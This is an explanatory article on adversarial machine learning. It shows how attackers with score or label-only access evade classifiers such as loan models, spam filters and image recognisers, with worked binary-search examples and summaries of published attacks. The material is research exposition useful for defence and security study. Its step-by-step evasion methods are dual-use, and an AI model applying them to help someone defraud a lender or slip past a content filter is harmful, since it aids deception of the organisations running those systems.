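# How attackers learn which inputs a machine-learning model will accept: trial and error, surrogate models and model inversion

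## What is an attacker trying to learn from a deployed model?

Organisations use machine-learning models called classifiers, which take a description of an item and return a class. A bank uses one to decide which loan applications to approve, and a mail provider uses one to separate spam from legitimate messages. A training procedure fits the classifier's rule to past examples, so no programmer writes it down. People whose applications or messages the classifier rejects have a reason to find out how it works, and many can start by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. The field of adversarial machine learning studies such attacks and the defences against them.

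The target model is the deployed model from which the attacker wants a particular answer. A query is one input that the attacker submits to the target model, together with the answer it returns. The attacker uses queries and any other available information to try to learn which inputs the target model will accept.

### Scores, thresholds and the decision boundary

In the loan example, the application form supplies a few features, the facts the model uses: income, existing debts, years in the present job and the amount requested. The model combines them into a score, such as an estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The bank approves applicants whose score meets a threshold, such as 90 percent, and rejects the rest.

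The income an applicant needs for approval depends on the other features. Someone with heavy debts, for example, needs a higher salary than someone with few. Every possible application can be pictured as a point on a map, with similar applications close together. The approvals fill one region and the declines another, and the line between them is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's decision changes. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the boundary is straight. A decision tree's boundary has steps, and a neural network's can be curved and folded. The same idea applies to models with hundreds of features, although nobody can draw the map.

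The model computes its score from the features alone, so two people whose forms contain the same entries get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. An applicant close to the boundary can cross it with a small change to the right features. The attacker therefore mostly wants to know about the boundary near their own input, including how far away it is and which features move the input towards it with the least effort.

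### Three levels of access

How hard this is depends on what the attacker can see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the system, from "black-box" attackers, who know little or nothing about its insides and can only query it. It then divides black-box attacks by whether the model's answers include scores, which gives three levels in total.

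An attacker who knows everything about the model can work out, without submitting anything to the bank, which change would move an application over the threshold. Few outsiders know this much. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study this case mainly to test a system against the worst attacker it could face.

An attacker who sees scores learns something from almost every query. Suppose a declined application scores 71 percent, and the same application with a smaller debt scores 74. Both are declined, but the attacker now knows that a smaller debt raises the score, and roughly by how much.

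With label-only access, the attacker sees the decision but no score, so the same two applications yield two identical refusals that reveal almost nothing. The useful evidence comes from pairs that straddle the decision boundary. If the bank approves one application and declines another that differs in only one entry, the attacker learns that this entry matters and which way it pushes the decision. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call such a pair a "sign witness", and their label-only attack on spam filters begins by searching for one.

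Real attackers often fall between these levels. An attacker may know which features a lender uses, or what type of model it runs, without knowing the weights. Vassilev and colleagues call this range "gray-box". They note that knowing the features is especially important in areas such as finance and cybersecurity, where a separate step turns raw data into features for the model.

### One accepted input is enough

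Mapping the whole boundary would take a lot of work, and an attacker who wants one loan doesn't need most of it. Lowd and Meek formalized this idea. Their attacker starts with one message that a spam filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit more messages to see whether each gets through. The attacker also has a cost function, which assigns each possible message a number for how much worse it serves the attacker's purpose than the ideal sales pitch. Removing the product's name, for example, would raise that number more than removing most other words. The attacker's goal is to find the message with the lowest number among those the filter lets through, or one with a number nearly as low.

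All the difficulty comes from the cost function. Lowd and Meek point out that if the attacker did not care which message got through, they could use the one they already had and would not need any queries. Similarly, anyone can guess that a rich loan applicant without debts will be approved, but the attacker wants approval for an application that departs as little as possible from their own circumstances, or from what they can credibly fake.

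Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) that finding such an input can be much easier than describing the model. They considered models for which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Learning the full boundary of such a region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Finding an accepted input that requires nearly the smallest possible change takes a number that grows only polynomially, which is much slower, at least when the size of the change is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature.

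An attacker who wants one favourable decision needs fewer queries than one who wants a faithful copy of the model, because more of the model can stay unknown. After any series of queries, many different models remain consistent with the answers so far. To get a faithful copy, the attacker has to continue until these candidates agree on nearly all inputs. To get one favourable decision, the attacker can stop after finding an input that every remaining candidate would accept, as long as none of them would accept another input that suits the attacker much better. The candidates may still disagree over large parts of the input space.

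Lowd and Meek show that in a linear model with only yes-or-no features (a word is present or absent), deciding whether a given feature can ever alter a decision is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Yet when all changes count equally, their algorithm finds an accepted input with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially. An attacker can therefore succeed without working out which features can affect the model's decisions.

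Both results assume conditions that favour the attacker, who knows the features, can submit any combination of values, and faces a model that stays fixed during the attack. Lowd and Meek call their assumptions an idealisation. Nelson and colleagues leave aside the attacker's need to avoid notice, although they remark that queries built around the input the attacker wants make the intention easier to infer. A public mail filter comes fairly close to these conditions, since anyone can open a test account and send messages to it. A bank that asks for documents with each application is much further from them.

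Lowd and Meek note that an attacker who has learned a model's exact parameters can find the lowest-cost accepted input under any cost function without further queries. That could justify a large initial effort for someone who wants approvals for many applicants in different circumstances.

### Three ways of finding out

Patrick Hall, who worked on data-science products at the software company H2O.ai, discussed attacks on machine-learning models used in ordinary business in a 2019 article for the technology publisher O'Reilly. Hall focused on linear and tree-based models that organisations train on fixed tables of data. He named three ways an attacker might learn which inputs receive a desired prediction: trial and error, surrogate models and social engineering.

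Trial and error means changing an input and seeing how the model responds. Hall also calls it "exploration" and "sensitivity analysis", and recommends it to model owners, who can use it to look for values that cause large swings in their own model's predictions.

A surrogate model is the attacker's own model, trained to make the same predictions as the target model. The attacker collects many of the target's predictions and trains the surrogate on them and the corresponding inputs. Hall calls the result a sandbox, where the attacker can plan an attack out of the owner's sight. How closely the surrogate matches the target depends on how many predictions the attacker can collect. An attacker can also get predictions without querying the model. Hall's example is the news organisation ProPublica, which matched outside data to the predictions of COMPAS, a proprietary model that estimates whether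 a defendant will reoffend.

Social engineering is getting information out of people, by deception or just by asking well. An attacker may learn more from an employee who explains over the phone why an application failed than from a hundred rejected applications.

The three routes differ in how many queries they require and when. An attacker using trial and error queries the target model throughout the search, while one who builds a surrogate makes most of the queries at the start and then continues the search in private. Social engineering may require no queries. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that an attacker who already knows enough about the training data and the algorithm may find damaging inputs without querying the model. An attacker can also combine the routes, for instance by learning from an employee which features matter and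 then varying only those.

Hall presented all this as brainstorming, disclaimed expertise in security, and reported no experiments. Hall also made the stronger claim that a determined attacker can in time learn more about an overcomplicated model than its owners know. That seems plausible where staff turnover is high and documentation is poor, but Hall gives no example. The list of routes is best read as a set of hypotheses. Other researchers had already tested some of them and have since tested others.

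### Evasion and impersonation

Hall distinguishes two ways an attacker can use knowledge of the boundary. In an adversarial example attack, the attacker engineers a row of data to get the wanted answer. The combination of values may look random, such as a short job history with an odd loan amount and an unusual repayment period. No real customer resembles this mixture, but it falls on the right side of the boundary. In an impersonation attack, which researchers also call mimicry, the attacker copies the profile of a real kind of customer who already gets favorable decisions from the model. Hall's example is a casino that gives free rooms to big spenders. The attacker learns which characteristics the model associates with big spenders and falsifies personal details to match. Hall compares the effect on the model to identity theft.

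An anomaly check might catch a strange combination of values because it stands out against ordinary data. A borrowed profile is ordinary by design, so a more likely sign of an attack is too many near-identical customers, which is why Hall proposes screening for duplicates.

Evasion here means altering an input so that the model does not make the unfavourable decision it otherwise would. Impersonation means presenting an input that the model classifies as a person or thing that receives favourable decisions. One attack can do both. Barreno and colleagues describe 2002 work by Tan and colleagues on intrusion detectors, which monitor other programs' system calls (requests to the operating system) and raise an alarm at unfamiliar sequences. Tan and colleagues rewrote known attacks to achieve the same ends through different calls. The detector examined only a short run of consecutive calls at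 a time, and every run of that length in the rewritten attack also occurred in normal activity, so the attack evaded the detector by mimicking harmless programs.

### "Exploratory" attacks, and two meanings of "model inversion"

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks in two ways. An attack is "causative" if the attacker influences the training data, and "exploratory" if the attacker leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the model already makes. Separately, an attack violates integrity if it gets harmful inputs through, and availability if it gets legitimate ones blocked. Learning what a finished model accepts, and using that to get a bad input past it, is therefore an "exploratory integrity" attack, a label that is still used. When the attacker learns by querying the model, Barreno and colleagues call it "probing". Corrupting the training data, now usually called poisoning, is a separate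 subject.

Hall also uses the old vocabulary, describing one of the three routes as an example of "exploratory reverse-engineering", but mainly calls it "inversion by surrogate models". This terminology is confusing. Hall uses "inversion" for any extraction of unauthorised information from a model, and treats training a surrogate as the way to do it. H2O.ai goes further on the page *Model inversion attack* in its security software documentation, defining the term as an attack that trains a surrogate to imitate the original model.

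The research term "model inversion" comes from *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), which studied models that recommend doses of the blood thinner warfarin. It used the term for an attack in which someone with access to the model and some demographic information about a patient predicts that patient's genetic markers. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended the idea to models that return a confidence value with each prediction, including face recognition models. In both papers, the attacker wants to learn facts about people rather than copy the model.

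Hall has also used the term this way. *Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019), a Future of Privacy Forum report that Hall co-wrote in the same year as the O'Reilly article, defines model inversion as recreating the data behind a model. It lists recreating the model itself separately, as model extraction. Researchers have continued to use the term this way. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classes inversion as an attack that leads from a model to data, and extraction as one that leads from a model to another model.

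The confusion has some basis, because one attack can prepare for the other. Hall expected a surrogate to help an attacker begin reconstructing sensitive training data, and Wang and Luan describe successful extraction as a step that makes inversion possible. But the two attacks achieve different things. An attacker could copy a loan model perfectly without learning any borrower's income, or reconstruct a recognisable image of one person's face without learning how the model treats everybody else. From here on, model extraction means building a surrogate from the target model's answers, and model inversion is used only in its research sense of reconstructing inputs or personal data from a model's outputs.

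## How many yes-or-no answers does it take to find an accepted input?

An attacker with label-only access can locate the decision boundary quickly by binary search, given one declined input and one approved input. The attacker submits the input halfway between the two, keeps the half that still has a decline at one end and an approval at the other, and repeats. Each query halves the stretch where the boundary can lie, so the search takes about log2(range / precision) queries, where the range is the distance between the two starting inputs and the precision is the error the attacker can tolerate. Making that error ten times smaller takes only three or four extra queries. Nelson and colleagues note that no other method has a better worst case.

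### A loan application in 25 queries

Suppose a lender computes the score

0.5 × income − 0.8 × card balance + 0.3 × years at address

and approves the application if the score is at least 2. Income is monthly, and both money amounts are in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 3, a card balance of 2 and one year at the address scores 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.3 = 0.2, so the lender declines. The applicant knows which three entries matter, but not the weights or the threshold, and wants an approval for an application that differs as little as possible from the true one. To keep the sums simple, a thousand dollars of income, a thousand dollars of balance and one year at the address each count as one unit of change.

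The attacker first changes only income. If they already know that the lender would approve an income of 19, the boundary lies between 3 and 19. At a precision of 0.1 (a hundred dollars), that range has 160 steps, and log2(160) is about 7.3, so the search takes up to 8 queries. The attacker submits 11 and 7, which the lender approves, then 5, 6 and 6.5, which it declines, then 6.8, 6.7 and 6.6, which it approves. If nothing else changes, income therefore has to rise by 3.6, from 3 to 6.6.

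A search over years at the address, from 1 to 17, takes another 8 queries and shows that an increase of 6 is enough. The card balance can only fall from 2 to 0, so the attacker tests it once, at 0. The model declines that input, which scores 1.8. The balance alone would have to fall by 2.25 for the model to accept, and the form doesn't allow a negative balance. But the attacker can leave the balance at 0 and use 8 more queries to search over income again, and this time an income of 3.4 is enough.

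| Change | Income, balance, years | Score | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Income only | 6.6, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Years only | 3, 2, 7 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Balance only, as far as it goes | 3, 0, 1 | 1.8 (declined) | 2.0 |
| Balance and income | 3.4, 0, 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The three searches and one test add up to 25 queries, and the best application they produce is also the cheapest one that exists.

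The same 25 answers reveal the lender's rule. An income rise of 3.6 has the same effect as six more years at the address, so a unit of income counts 6 / 3.6, or about 1.67, times as much as a year. Clearing a balance of 2 lowered the required income from 6.6 to 3.4, so a unit of balance counts 3.2 / 2 = 1.6 times as much as a unit of income, in the opposite direction. The attacker can now write the rule as income − 1.6 × balance + 0.6 × years ≥ 4, which makes the same decisions as the lender's own formula. Approvals and declines can never reveal the original 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decision. The ratios are also slightly blurred: with searches that stop at 0.1, the attacker knows only that the ratio of income to years lies between about 1.64 and 1.71. (An attacker who could see scores would need only a handful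 of queries to get the weights.)

### Reverse engineering a linear model

Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can do something similar to any linear model with continuous features. To calculate an input's cost, they multiply the size of the change to each feature by that feature's cost per unit, then add the results. They call the lowest cost of any accepted input the minimal adversarial cost, which is 2.4 in the loan example.

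The algorithm starts from one rejected and one accepted input. The attacker changes the entries of the rejected input one at a time to match the accepted one, until the decision flips. The entry that flipped it must have a non-zero weight, and a binary search on that entry finds an input almost exactly on the boundary. The attacker then moves the same entry one unit away from the boundary and measures how far each other feature must move to bring the input back, doubling the step until the decision changes and then using a binary search. A feature with twice the weight needs half the movement, so the distances give the weights up to a common scale factor.

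With the weights in hand, the attacker needs to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because changing any other feature would move the score less for the same cost. Lowd and Meek conclude that an attacker can get within any chosen percentage of the minimal adversarial cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. In the loan example, the feature to change is the card balance, and the recommended change of 2.25 is the impossible one because the theorem allows features to take any value, including values the loan form doesn't accept.

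Features that are only present or absent, such as words in an email, call for another method because they can't be changed gradually. The attacker can see the effect of a word only in a message so close to the boundary that adding or removing that word changes the filter's answer, so it can be hard to find out whether a word matters. Lowd and Meek's algorithm avoids this problem by starting from a message that the filter accepts. It lists every difference between that message and the ideal sales pitch, and undoes each one that it can without the message being rejected. Then it tries to replace two differences with a single new one. It stops when neither kind of step produces a message that the filter accepts.

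The algorithm's final message is guaranteed to have at most twice the minimum number of changes. If another accepted message had fewer than half as many changes, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful changes in the final message combined, and the algorithm would have replaced those two with that one.

Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker could vary only words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, or 1,000 random ones. In the median run, the attacker changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the list, and came within 17 percent of the minimum. No run that got started ended more than 50 percent above the minimum.

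The attack took many more queries than in the loan example. Medians ranged from about 9,000 with the random words to 261,000 with the full dictionary, and the worst run took almost 6.5 million. In 16 percent of the runs against one filter and 28 percent against the other, the attacker never found a first pair of messages that differed in one word and got different answers. Lowd and Meek thought that a real attacker could usually overcome this by starting from another pair of emails. They designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse rather than to minimise queries, so the figures are a poor guide to how few queries a skilled spammer would need.

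### Finding a cheap input without learning the boundary

Nelson and colleagues' method also works on curved boundaries, as long as the rejected or the accepted region is convex. For example, a fraud detector that rejects everything within a sphere around a known fraud has a convex rejected region. A detector that accepts only what lies within a sphere of normal behaviour has a convex accepted region.

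Suppose the rejected region is convex. The inputs that the attacker can reach at a cost of at most C form a "cost ball" around the ideal input. When the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, the ball is a diamond for two features and an octahedron for three. With D features it has 2D corners, each reached by raising or lowering a single feature as far as C allows.

If the model rejects all 2D corners, it rejects the whole ball, because every other input in the ball is a weighted average of corners, and a convex region that contains the corners also contains all their averages. The minimal adversarial cost must then be greater than C. If the model accepts one of the corners, the attacker has an accepted input that costs C. The attacker therefore needs at most 2D queries to learn whether the minimum is above C, although the ball contains infinitely many inputs.

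The rest is a binary search on C. Because the attacker wants to be within some percentage of the minimum, each new C is the geometric mean of the current upper and lower bounds (the square root of their product) rather than the point halfway between them. The number of halvings, L, is

L = log2( log(upper bound / lower bound) / log(1 + ε) ), rounded up,

where ε is the permitted excess over the minimum. If the minimum lies somewhere between 0.1 and 16 and the attacker wants to come within 1 percent of it, L is 9.

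Testing every corner at every halving would take up to 2DL queries. Nelson and colleagues reduce this by searching deeply in one direction before checking the others. The attacker picks one corner direction, does about √L halvings along it, then tests the remaining directions at the resulting lower bound. If the model rejects them all, the bound holds, and the attacker has completed about √L halvings with one round of checks. If the model accepts one, that input sets the new upper bound, and the attacker can drop every direction in which the model has rejected an input at that bound, since convexity rules out accepted inputs below it there. The total number of queries is O(L + √L·D), meaning it grows no faster than a fixed multiple of L + √L·D.

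They also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L. Even with a single feature, the attacker needs L halvings. D queries are needed because fewer than D rejected inputs, together with the ideal input, all fit in a flat slice of the space. The model might reject that slice and a small neighbourhood of the ideal input, but accept nearby inputs just outside them. The attacker could not tell this model, from the answers received, apart from one that rejects everything for a long way in all directions.

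For a model with 1,000 features and L = 9, testing all the corners could take 18,000 queries. The improved search needs at most about 14,000, and the theoretical minimum is 1,000. The saving is modest because L is small, as it is in most realistic cases, since L depends on the range only through a logarithm of a logarithm.

When the accepted region is the convex one, checking the corners of the ball is not enough, because the region can cross a flat side without touching a corner. Nelson and colleagues instead use a random walk to sample the accepted region, repeatedly cutting away the parts too far from the ball's center. This method succeeds with high probability, but the number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, which counts as efficient in theory but is ten billion for 100 features.

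### Why evasion can be easier than reverse engineering

Nelson and colleagues rely on *Learning convex bodies is hard* (Goyal and Rademacher, 2009) for their claim that learning the whole boundary can take exponentially many queries. Goyal and Rademacher construct a family of convex regions for which the number of random samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the square root of the number of features. They add that deterministic methods that choose their own queries also need exponentially many, because anyone who had learned the region could compute its volume, and earlier work had shown that deterministic methods need exponentially many queries to estimate the volume.

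Some experimental evidence also suggests that an attacker does not need an accurate copy of the target model. In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) attacked models trained on ten public datasets, using only accept-or-reject answers and a budget of 1,000 queries. Their attacker started out knowing only the features and their ranges. On a credit dataset with 61 features, it took an average of about three random inputs to find a starting point. On network-intrusion data, the attacker's linear copy of the target model classified only 55 percent of the original records correctly, yet the target accepted 93 percent of the attack inputs generated using the copy.

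Their attacker had an easier task than the loan applicant, because any accepted input would do. Success also depended on the target model. A decision tree trained on spam data accepted only 8 to 11 percent of the attack inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic attribute this to the tree's reliance on a few key features that the attacker's random changes tended to miss.

### Straight-line distance is much harder

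The corner argument depends on how the attacker measures change. Euclidean, or straight-line, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it stays small when a change is spread thinly over many features. Moving 100 features by 0.1 each gives a plain sum of 10 but a straight-line distance of only 1.

A Euclidean cost ball is round, so it has no corners to test. If the rejected region is convex and the model rejects a set of points on the ball's surface, the attacker can rule out everything inside the flat-sided shape that those points span. A lower-cost accepted input could still lie in the bulges between that shape and the ball's surface. To guarantee a result within 10 percent of the minimum cost, the attacker needs enough points for the shape to enclose a ball about 91 percent as wide as the original, and that number grows exponentially with the number of features.

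Nelson and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of queries any method needs: α to the power (D − 2)/2, where D is the number of features, ε is the margin and α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1). For a 10 percent margin, the bound is about 7 million queries with 20 features and more than 10^37 with 100. It falls to about 13 for an attacker with 20 features who would accept twice the minimum.

These are worst cases over all convex rejected regions. A particular model may be far easier to attack, as a linear model certainly is. The theorem also concerns proving that a much smaller change to the input would not work, which an attacker may not care about. Attacks on image classifiers commonly use Euclidean distance and need only find a change small enough for the attacker's purpose.

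### What the limit on the card balance does to the argument

The corner argument fails in the loan example, even though the example is linear, so its rejected region is convex, and the cost is a plain sum of changes. The cost ball with C = 2.4 has six corners, and the lender would approve only the one with a balance of −0.4, which the attacker cannot submit. An attacker who trusted the argument would wrongly conclude that no approval is available at 2.4 and would move on to the income-only application at 3.6, a cost 50 percent higher than necessary. The lender would approve the application with no balance and an income of 3.4, which has a cost of 2.4, but it lies on an edge of the ball between the impossible corner and another one.

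An impossible application is as useless to the attacker as a declined one, and adding the impossible applications to the rejected region makes that region non-convex. For example, the lender declines the original application (3, 2, 1), and (9, −1, 1) is impossible. The point halfway between them, (6, 0.5, 1), scores 2.9, and the lender approves it.

Nelson and colleagues leave features that the attacker cannot change out of the search. That doesn't help here, since leaving out the card balance also leads to 3.6. The difficulty comes from a feature that can change, but only up to a limit. An attacker who knows the limit can cut the ball off at a balance of 0 and test the new corners, one of which is the best application. With many limited features, however, the number of such corners can grow exponentially. The accepted region is still convex, so the random-walk method would work in principle,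 but it would take many more queries.

For a linear model, it is easier to learn the weights. The attacker changes the feature with the most weight per unit of cost until it reaches its limit, then moves on to the next best. That gives a change of 2 units in balance and 0.4 in income. So the advantage of not having to learn the boundary comes partly from the idealised assumption that any feature can take any value. Many entries on loan forms have limits, so a rough idea of the weights is useful there.

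### Costly refusals, hidden features and changing models

The number of queries is an incomplete measure of an attack on a security system, because some queries usually do the attacker more harm than others. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a filter for harmful content, which lets ordinary uploads through but may suspend an account after a rejected one. The paper proposes multiplying the total number of queries by a small weight and adding the number of rejected queries multiplied by a much larger weight. In its tests of five published attacks on an image classifier, between 50 and 84 percent of the queries got the answer that the attacker was trying to avoid.

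An attacker can get fewer rejections by making more queries that the model accepts. In the loan example, the binary search over income used 8 queries and got 3 declines. The attacker could instead start at an income of 19, which the lender approves, and lower it by 0.1 at a time until the first decline. That takes 125 queries but only one decline. Debenedetti and colleagues built attacks on this principle that cut the number of rejected queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though in some cases they needed far more queries overall.

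Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that accepted queries also use up an attacker's resources. They imagine a social network that allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after ten violations. An attack with 100 rejected posts and a million accepted ones would use up 10 accounts because of the rejections and around 400 because of the daily limit. Their search divides the range according to how much a rejection counts relative to an acceptance. If a rejection counts nine times as much, the attacker tests the point one tenth of the way from the accepted end. With equal weights this is ordinary binary search, and as the weight of a rejection grows without limit, it becomes the step-by-step descent. When a rejection counted 1,000 times as much, they found that the weighted query total for binary search was about 2.5 times that of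 their method.

Even the more careful searches may be too conspicuous. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion, argues that a few hundred rejected queries are more than enough to alert defenders. A lender would probably become suspicious well before that. Twenty-five applications from one person, with the income jumping from 11 to 7 to 5, would look odd to anyone who compared them.

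Assuming that the attacker knows the model's features is also generous. The spam experiment suggests that a partial list can be enough. In the median run, attackers limited to 1,000 words came slightly closer to the minimum than those with the full dictionary, and they used far fewer queries. But these attackers could add or remove words at will. Nelson and colleagues stress that a real attacker has to submit an actual email or file, which the system then converts into features. It is generally difficult to work backwards from desired feature values to an object that produces them.

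Binary search also relies on every answer being right. Suppose the lender's system occasionally answers at random and wrongly approves the income of 5. The attacker discards everything above 5, sees only declines from then on, and concludes that 5 is the boundary, although that application scores only 1.2. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, an 8-query search has only a 43 percent chance of getting every answer right. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 80 percent but takes 24 queries. This improvement requires the errors to be independent, so repeating a question doesn't help if the system always gives the same wrong answer to the same input.

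Lowd and Meek left open how well their methods would work against noisy or frequently retrained models, and Nelson and colleagues raised the same question about a model that adapts while the attacker is querying it. Retraining can undo even a successful search, because the accepted input that needs the least change lies right at the boundary. If the lender raises the threshold from 2 to 2.2, the application with no balance and an income of 3.4 fails, and the applicant now needs an income of 3.8. An attacker who expects the model to change can choose an input further past the boundary from the start, but this means altering the input more.

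## How does trial and error work on images, which have thousands of values?

In the loan example, eight queries were enough to find how much one entry had to change. A standard test image for an image classifier is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, and each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. That makes 150,528 values, so eight queries for each would take about 1.2 million queries in total.

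Almost all of those queries would be wasted, because a single value rarely has much effect. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1, and changing it moves the model's score by a thousandth of the change, up for some values and down for others. Taking one value all the way from 0 to 1 moves the score by only 0.001. But changing all 150,528 values by 0.05, each in the direction that helps, moves it by about 7.5. (A change of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.)

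Attackers therefore change many values at once. They look for a good direction, which specifies whether to raise or lower each value and by how much relative to the others. They then use a binary search to find how far they must move in that direction before the model's decision changes.

Attacks on images stop once the change is small enough, so Nelson and colleagues' lower bound for straight-line distance does not rule them out. Reaching that point usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries, though in some recent tests it took a few dozen.

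Researchers limit the size of the change and count an attack as successful if it stays within that limit. Some measure the change by Euclidean distance, while others limit the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 0.05 allows every value to move by up to 0.05. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular label.

### Estimating a slope from scores

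An attacker who sees scores can measure whether a direction is any good. They add a small amount h of a random direction u to the image x, subtract the same amount from another copy, and compare the two scores:

slope along u ≈ (s(x + hu) − s(x − hu)) / 2h

Suppose s is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, h is 0.01, and the two scores are 0.899 and 0.901. The slope is −0.1, so moving along u lowers the score. The attacker measures the slope for many random directions, multiplies each u by its slope, and averages the results to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The attacker then moves the image a little way in the opposite direction and repeats the process.

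A rough estimate of the slopes is often enough. Earlier work on SignHunter, a score-based attack, suggested that an attacker who knows whether to raise or lower the 20 to 30 percent of values with the steepest slopes can succeed on more than 70 percent of images, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) point out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that deployed systems rarely return scores. If a system does return them, its owner can add randomness to the model, which easily hides the small differences in score that the attacker is trying to measure.

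### Following the decision boundary

With label-only access, both copies of the image in the example above would probably get the correct label, so the attacker would learn nothing about the slope. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack avoids this by working at the boundary, where small changes affect the label.

The attack starts from an image that already gets a label the attacker wants, however different it is from the original. For an untargeted attack, the attacker can generate random pixels until the model returns a wrong label. For a targeted attack, the attacker can use any image with the target label, such as a dog photo if the goal is to have a cat photo labeled "dog". The attack then changes the image slightly at random, keeping it the same distance from the original. If the image still gets a label the attacker wants, the attack moves it slightly closer to the original and checks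 again. It undoes any change that loses the label, so the image gradually comes to resemble the original while the model still mislabels it.

The attack adjusts its step sizes. A smooth boundary is nearly flat over short distances, so about half of the random sideways steps should leave the image with the wanted label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much for steps of that size, and the attack shortens them.

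On three ImageNet classifiers (models trained to sort photos into 1,000 classes), the Boundary Attack ended with smaller changes to the images than one strong white-box attack and larger changes than another. Brendel and colleagues also used it on two commercial Clarifai models that recognised brands and celebrities.

Its weakness was the number of queries, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, considered impractical for real-world use. They noted that the Boundary Attack discards every step that loses the wanted label, even though the failure shows something about where the boundary lies. Their own attack uses the failures too. At a point on the boundary, it estimates the perpendicular direction v as

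v = (1/B) × [φ(x + δu₁)u₁ + φ(x + δu₂)u₂ + … + φ(x + δu_B)u_B]

Here x is an image almost exactly on the boundary, and u₁ to u_B are B random directions, each of length 1. Each probe is a small distance δ from x. The function φ equals +1 if the model gives the probe a label that the attacker wants, and −1 otherwise. The result points from the boundary into the region the attacker wants.

For example, suppose an image had only two values, and the boundary was a vertical line with the wanted region on its right. The attacker sends probes in the directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The formula keeps the first two, which land on the right, and reverses the other two, which land on the left, to (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The average of the four is (0.7, −0.1), about 8 degrees from the true perpendicular, (1, 0).

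The estimate is much worse with 150,528 values, because nearly every random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the average of 100 probes is nearly 89 degrees from the perpendicular, compared with about 90 degrees for a random guess. The attack has to build on this slight advantage over many rounds.

In each round, the algorithm estimates v and moves the image along v into the wanted region, shortening the move if the image loses the wanted label. A binary search back towards the original image then finds a new boundary point, usually closer to the original than the last one. The algorithm stops making progress when the line from the original to the boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary. Chen and colleagues proved that a version with exact gradients converges to such a point if the boundary is smooth. This point may be the closest to the original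 in its neighbourhood, but a closer one can exist elsewhere on the boundary.

A later test by Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, indicates how many queries HopSkipJump needs. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the average Euclidean change was 29.0 after 1,000 queries and 4.7 after 10,000. Spread evenly, these changes would be about 0.075 and 0.012 per value.

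### Reducing the direction to plus and minus signs

When the limit applies to the largest change to any value, successful attacks often change every value by the same amount, some up and some down. The direction can then be a list of plus and minus signs, d. For each list, the attacker can measure

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which F(x + r·d) ≠ y

where x is the original image, y is its correct label, F gives the model's label, and r is the amount by which every value changes. The attacker looks for the list of signs with the smallest g(d). In a targeted attack, the condition is instead that F(x + r·d) equals the target label.

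*RayS* (Chen, 2020) introduced a search of this kind. It starts with all plus signs, which brighten the whole image, and uses a binary search to find g. It then flips the signs in one half of the image at a time, then in each quarter, each eighth and so on, and keeps a flip only if g falls. Flipping large blocks first makes sense because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction.

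Suppose an image has four values, and its label changes once 3a − b − 2c + e reaches 0.8, where a, b, c and e are the changes to those values. The attacker does not know this rule, but can find g for each list of signs using only the model's labels.

| Signs | g(d) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 0.80 | Starting point |
| − − + + | Label never changes | Reject |
| + + − − | 0.27 | Keep |
| − + − − | Label never changes | Reject |
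| + − − − | 0.16 | Keep |
| + − + − | 0.80 | Reject |
| + − − + | 0.11 | Keep |

The last list is the best possible one. On a real image, the search stops long before it reaches individual values.

Chen also proposed RayS as a check on models that seem harder to fool than they are. On some recent defences, accuracy under RayS was up to 28 percent lower than under PGD, a standard white-box attack that follows the model's exact gradients.

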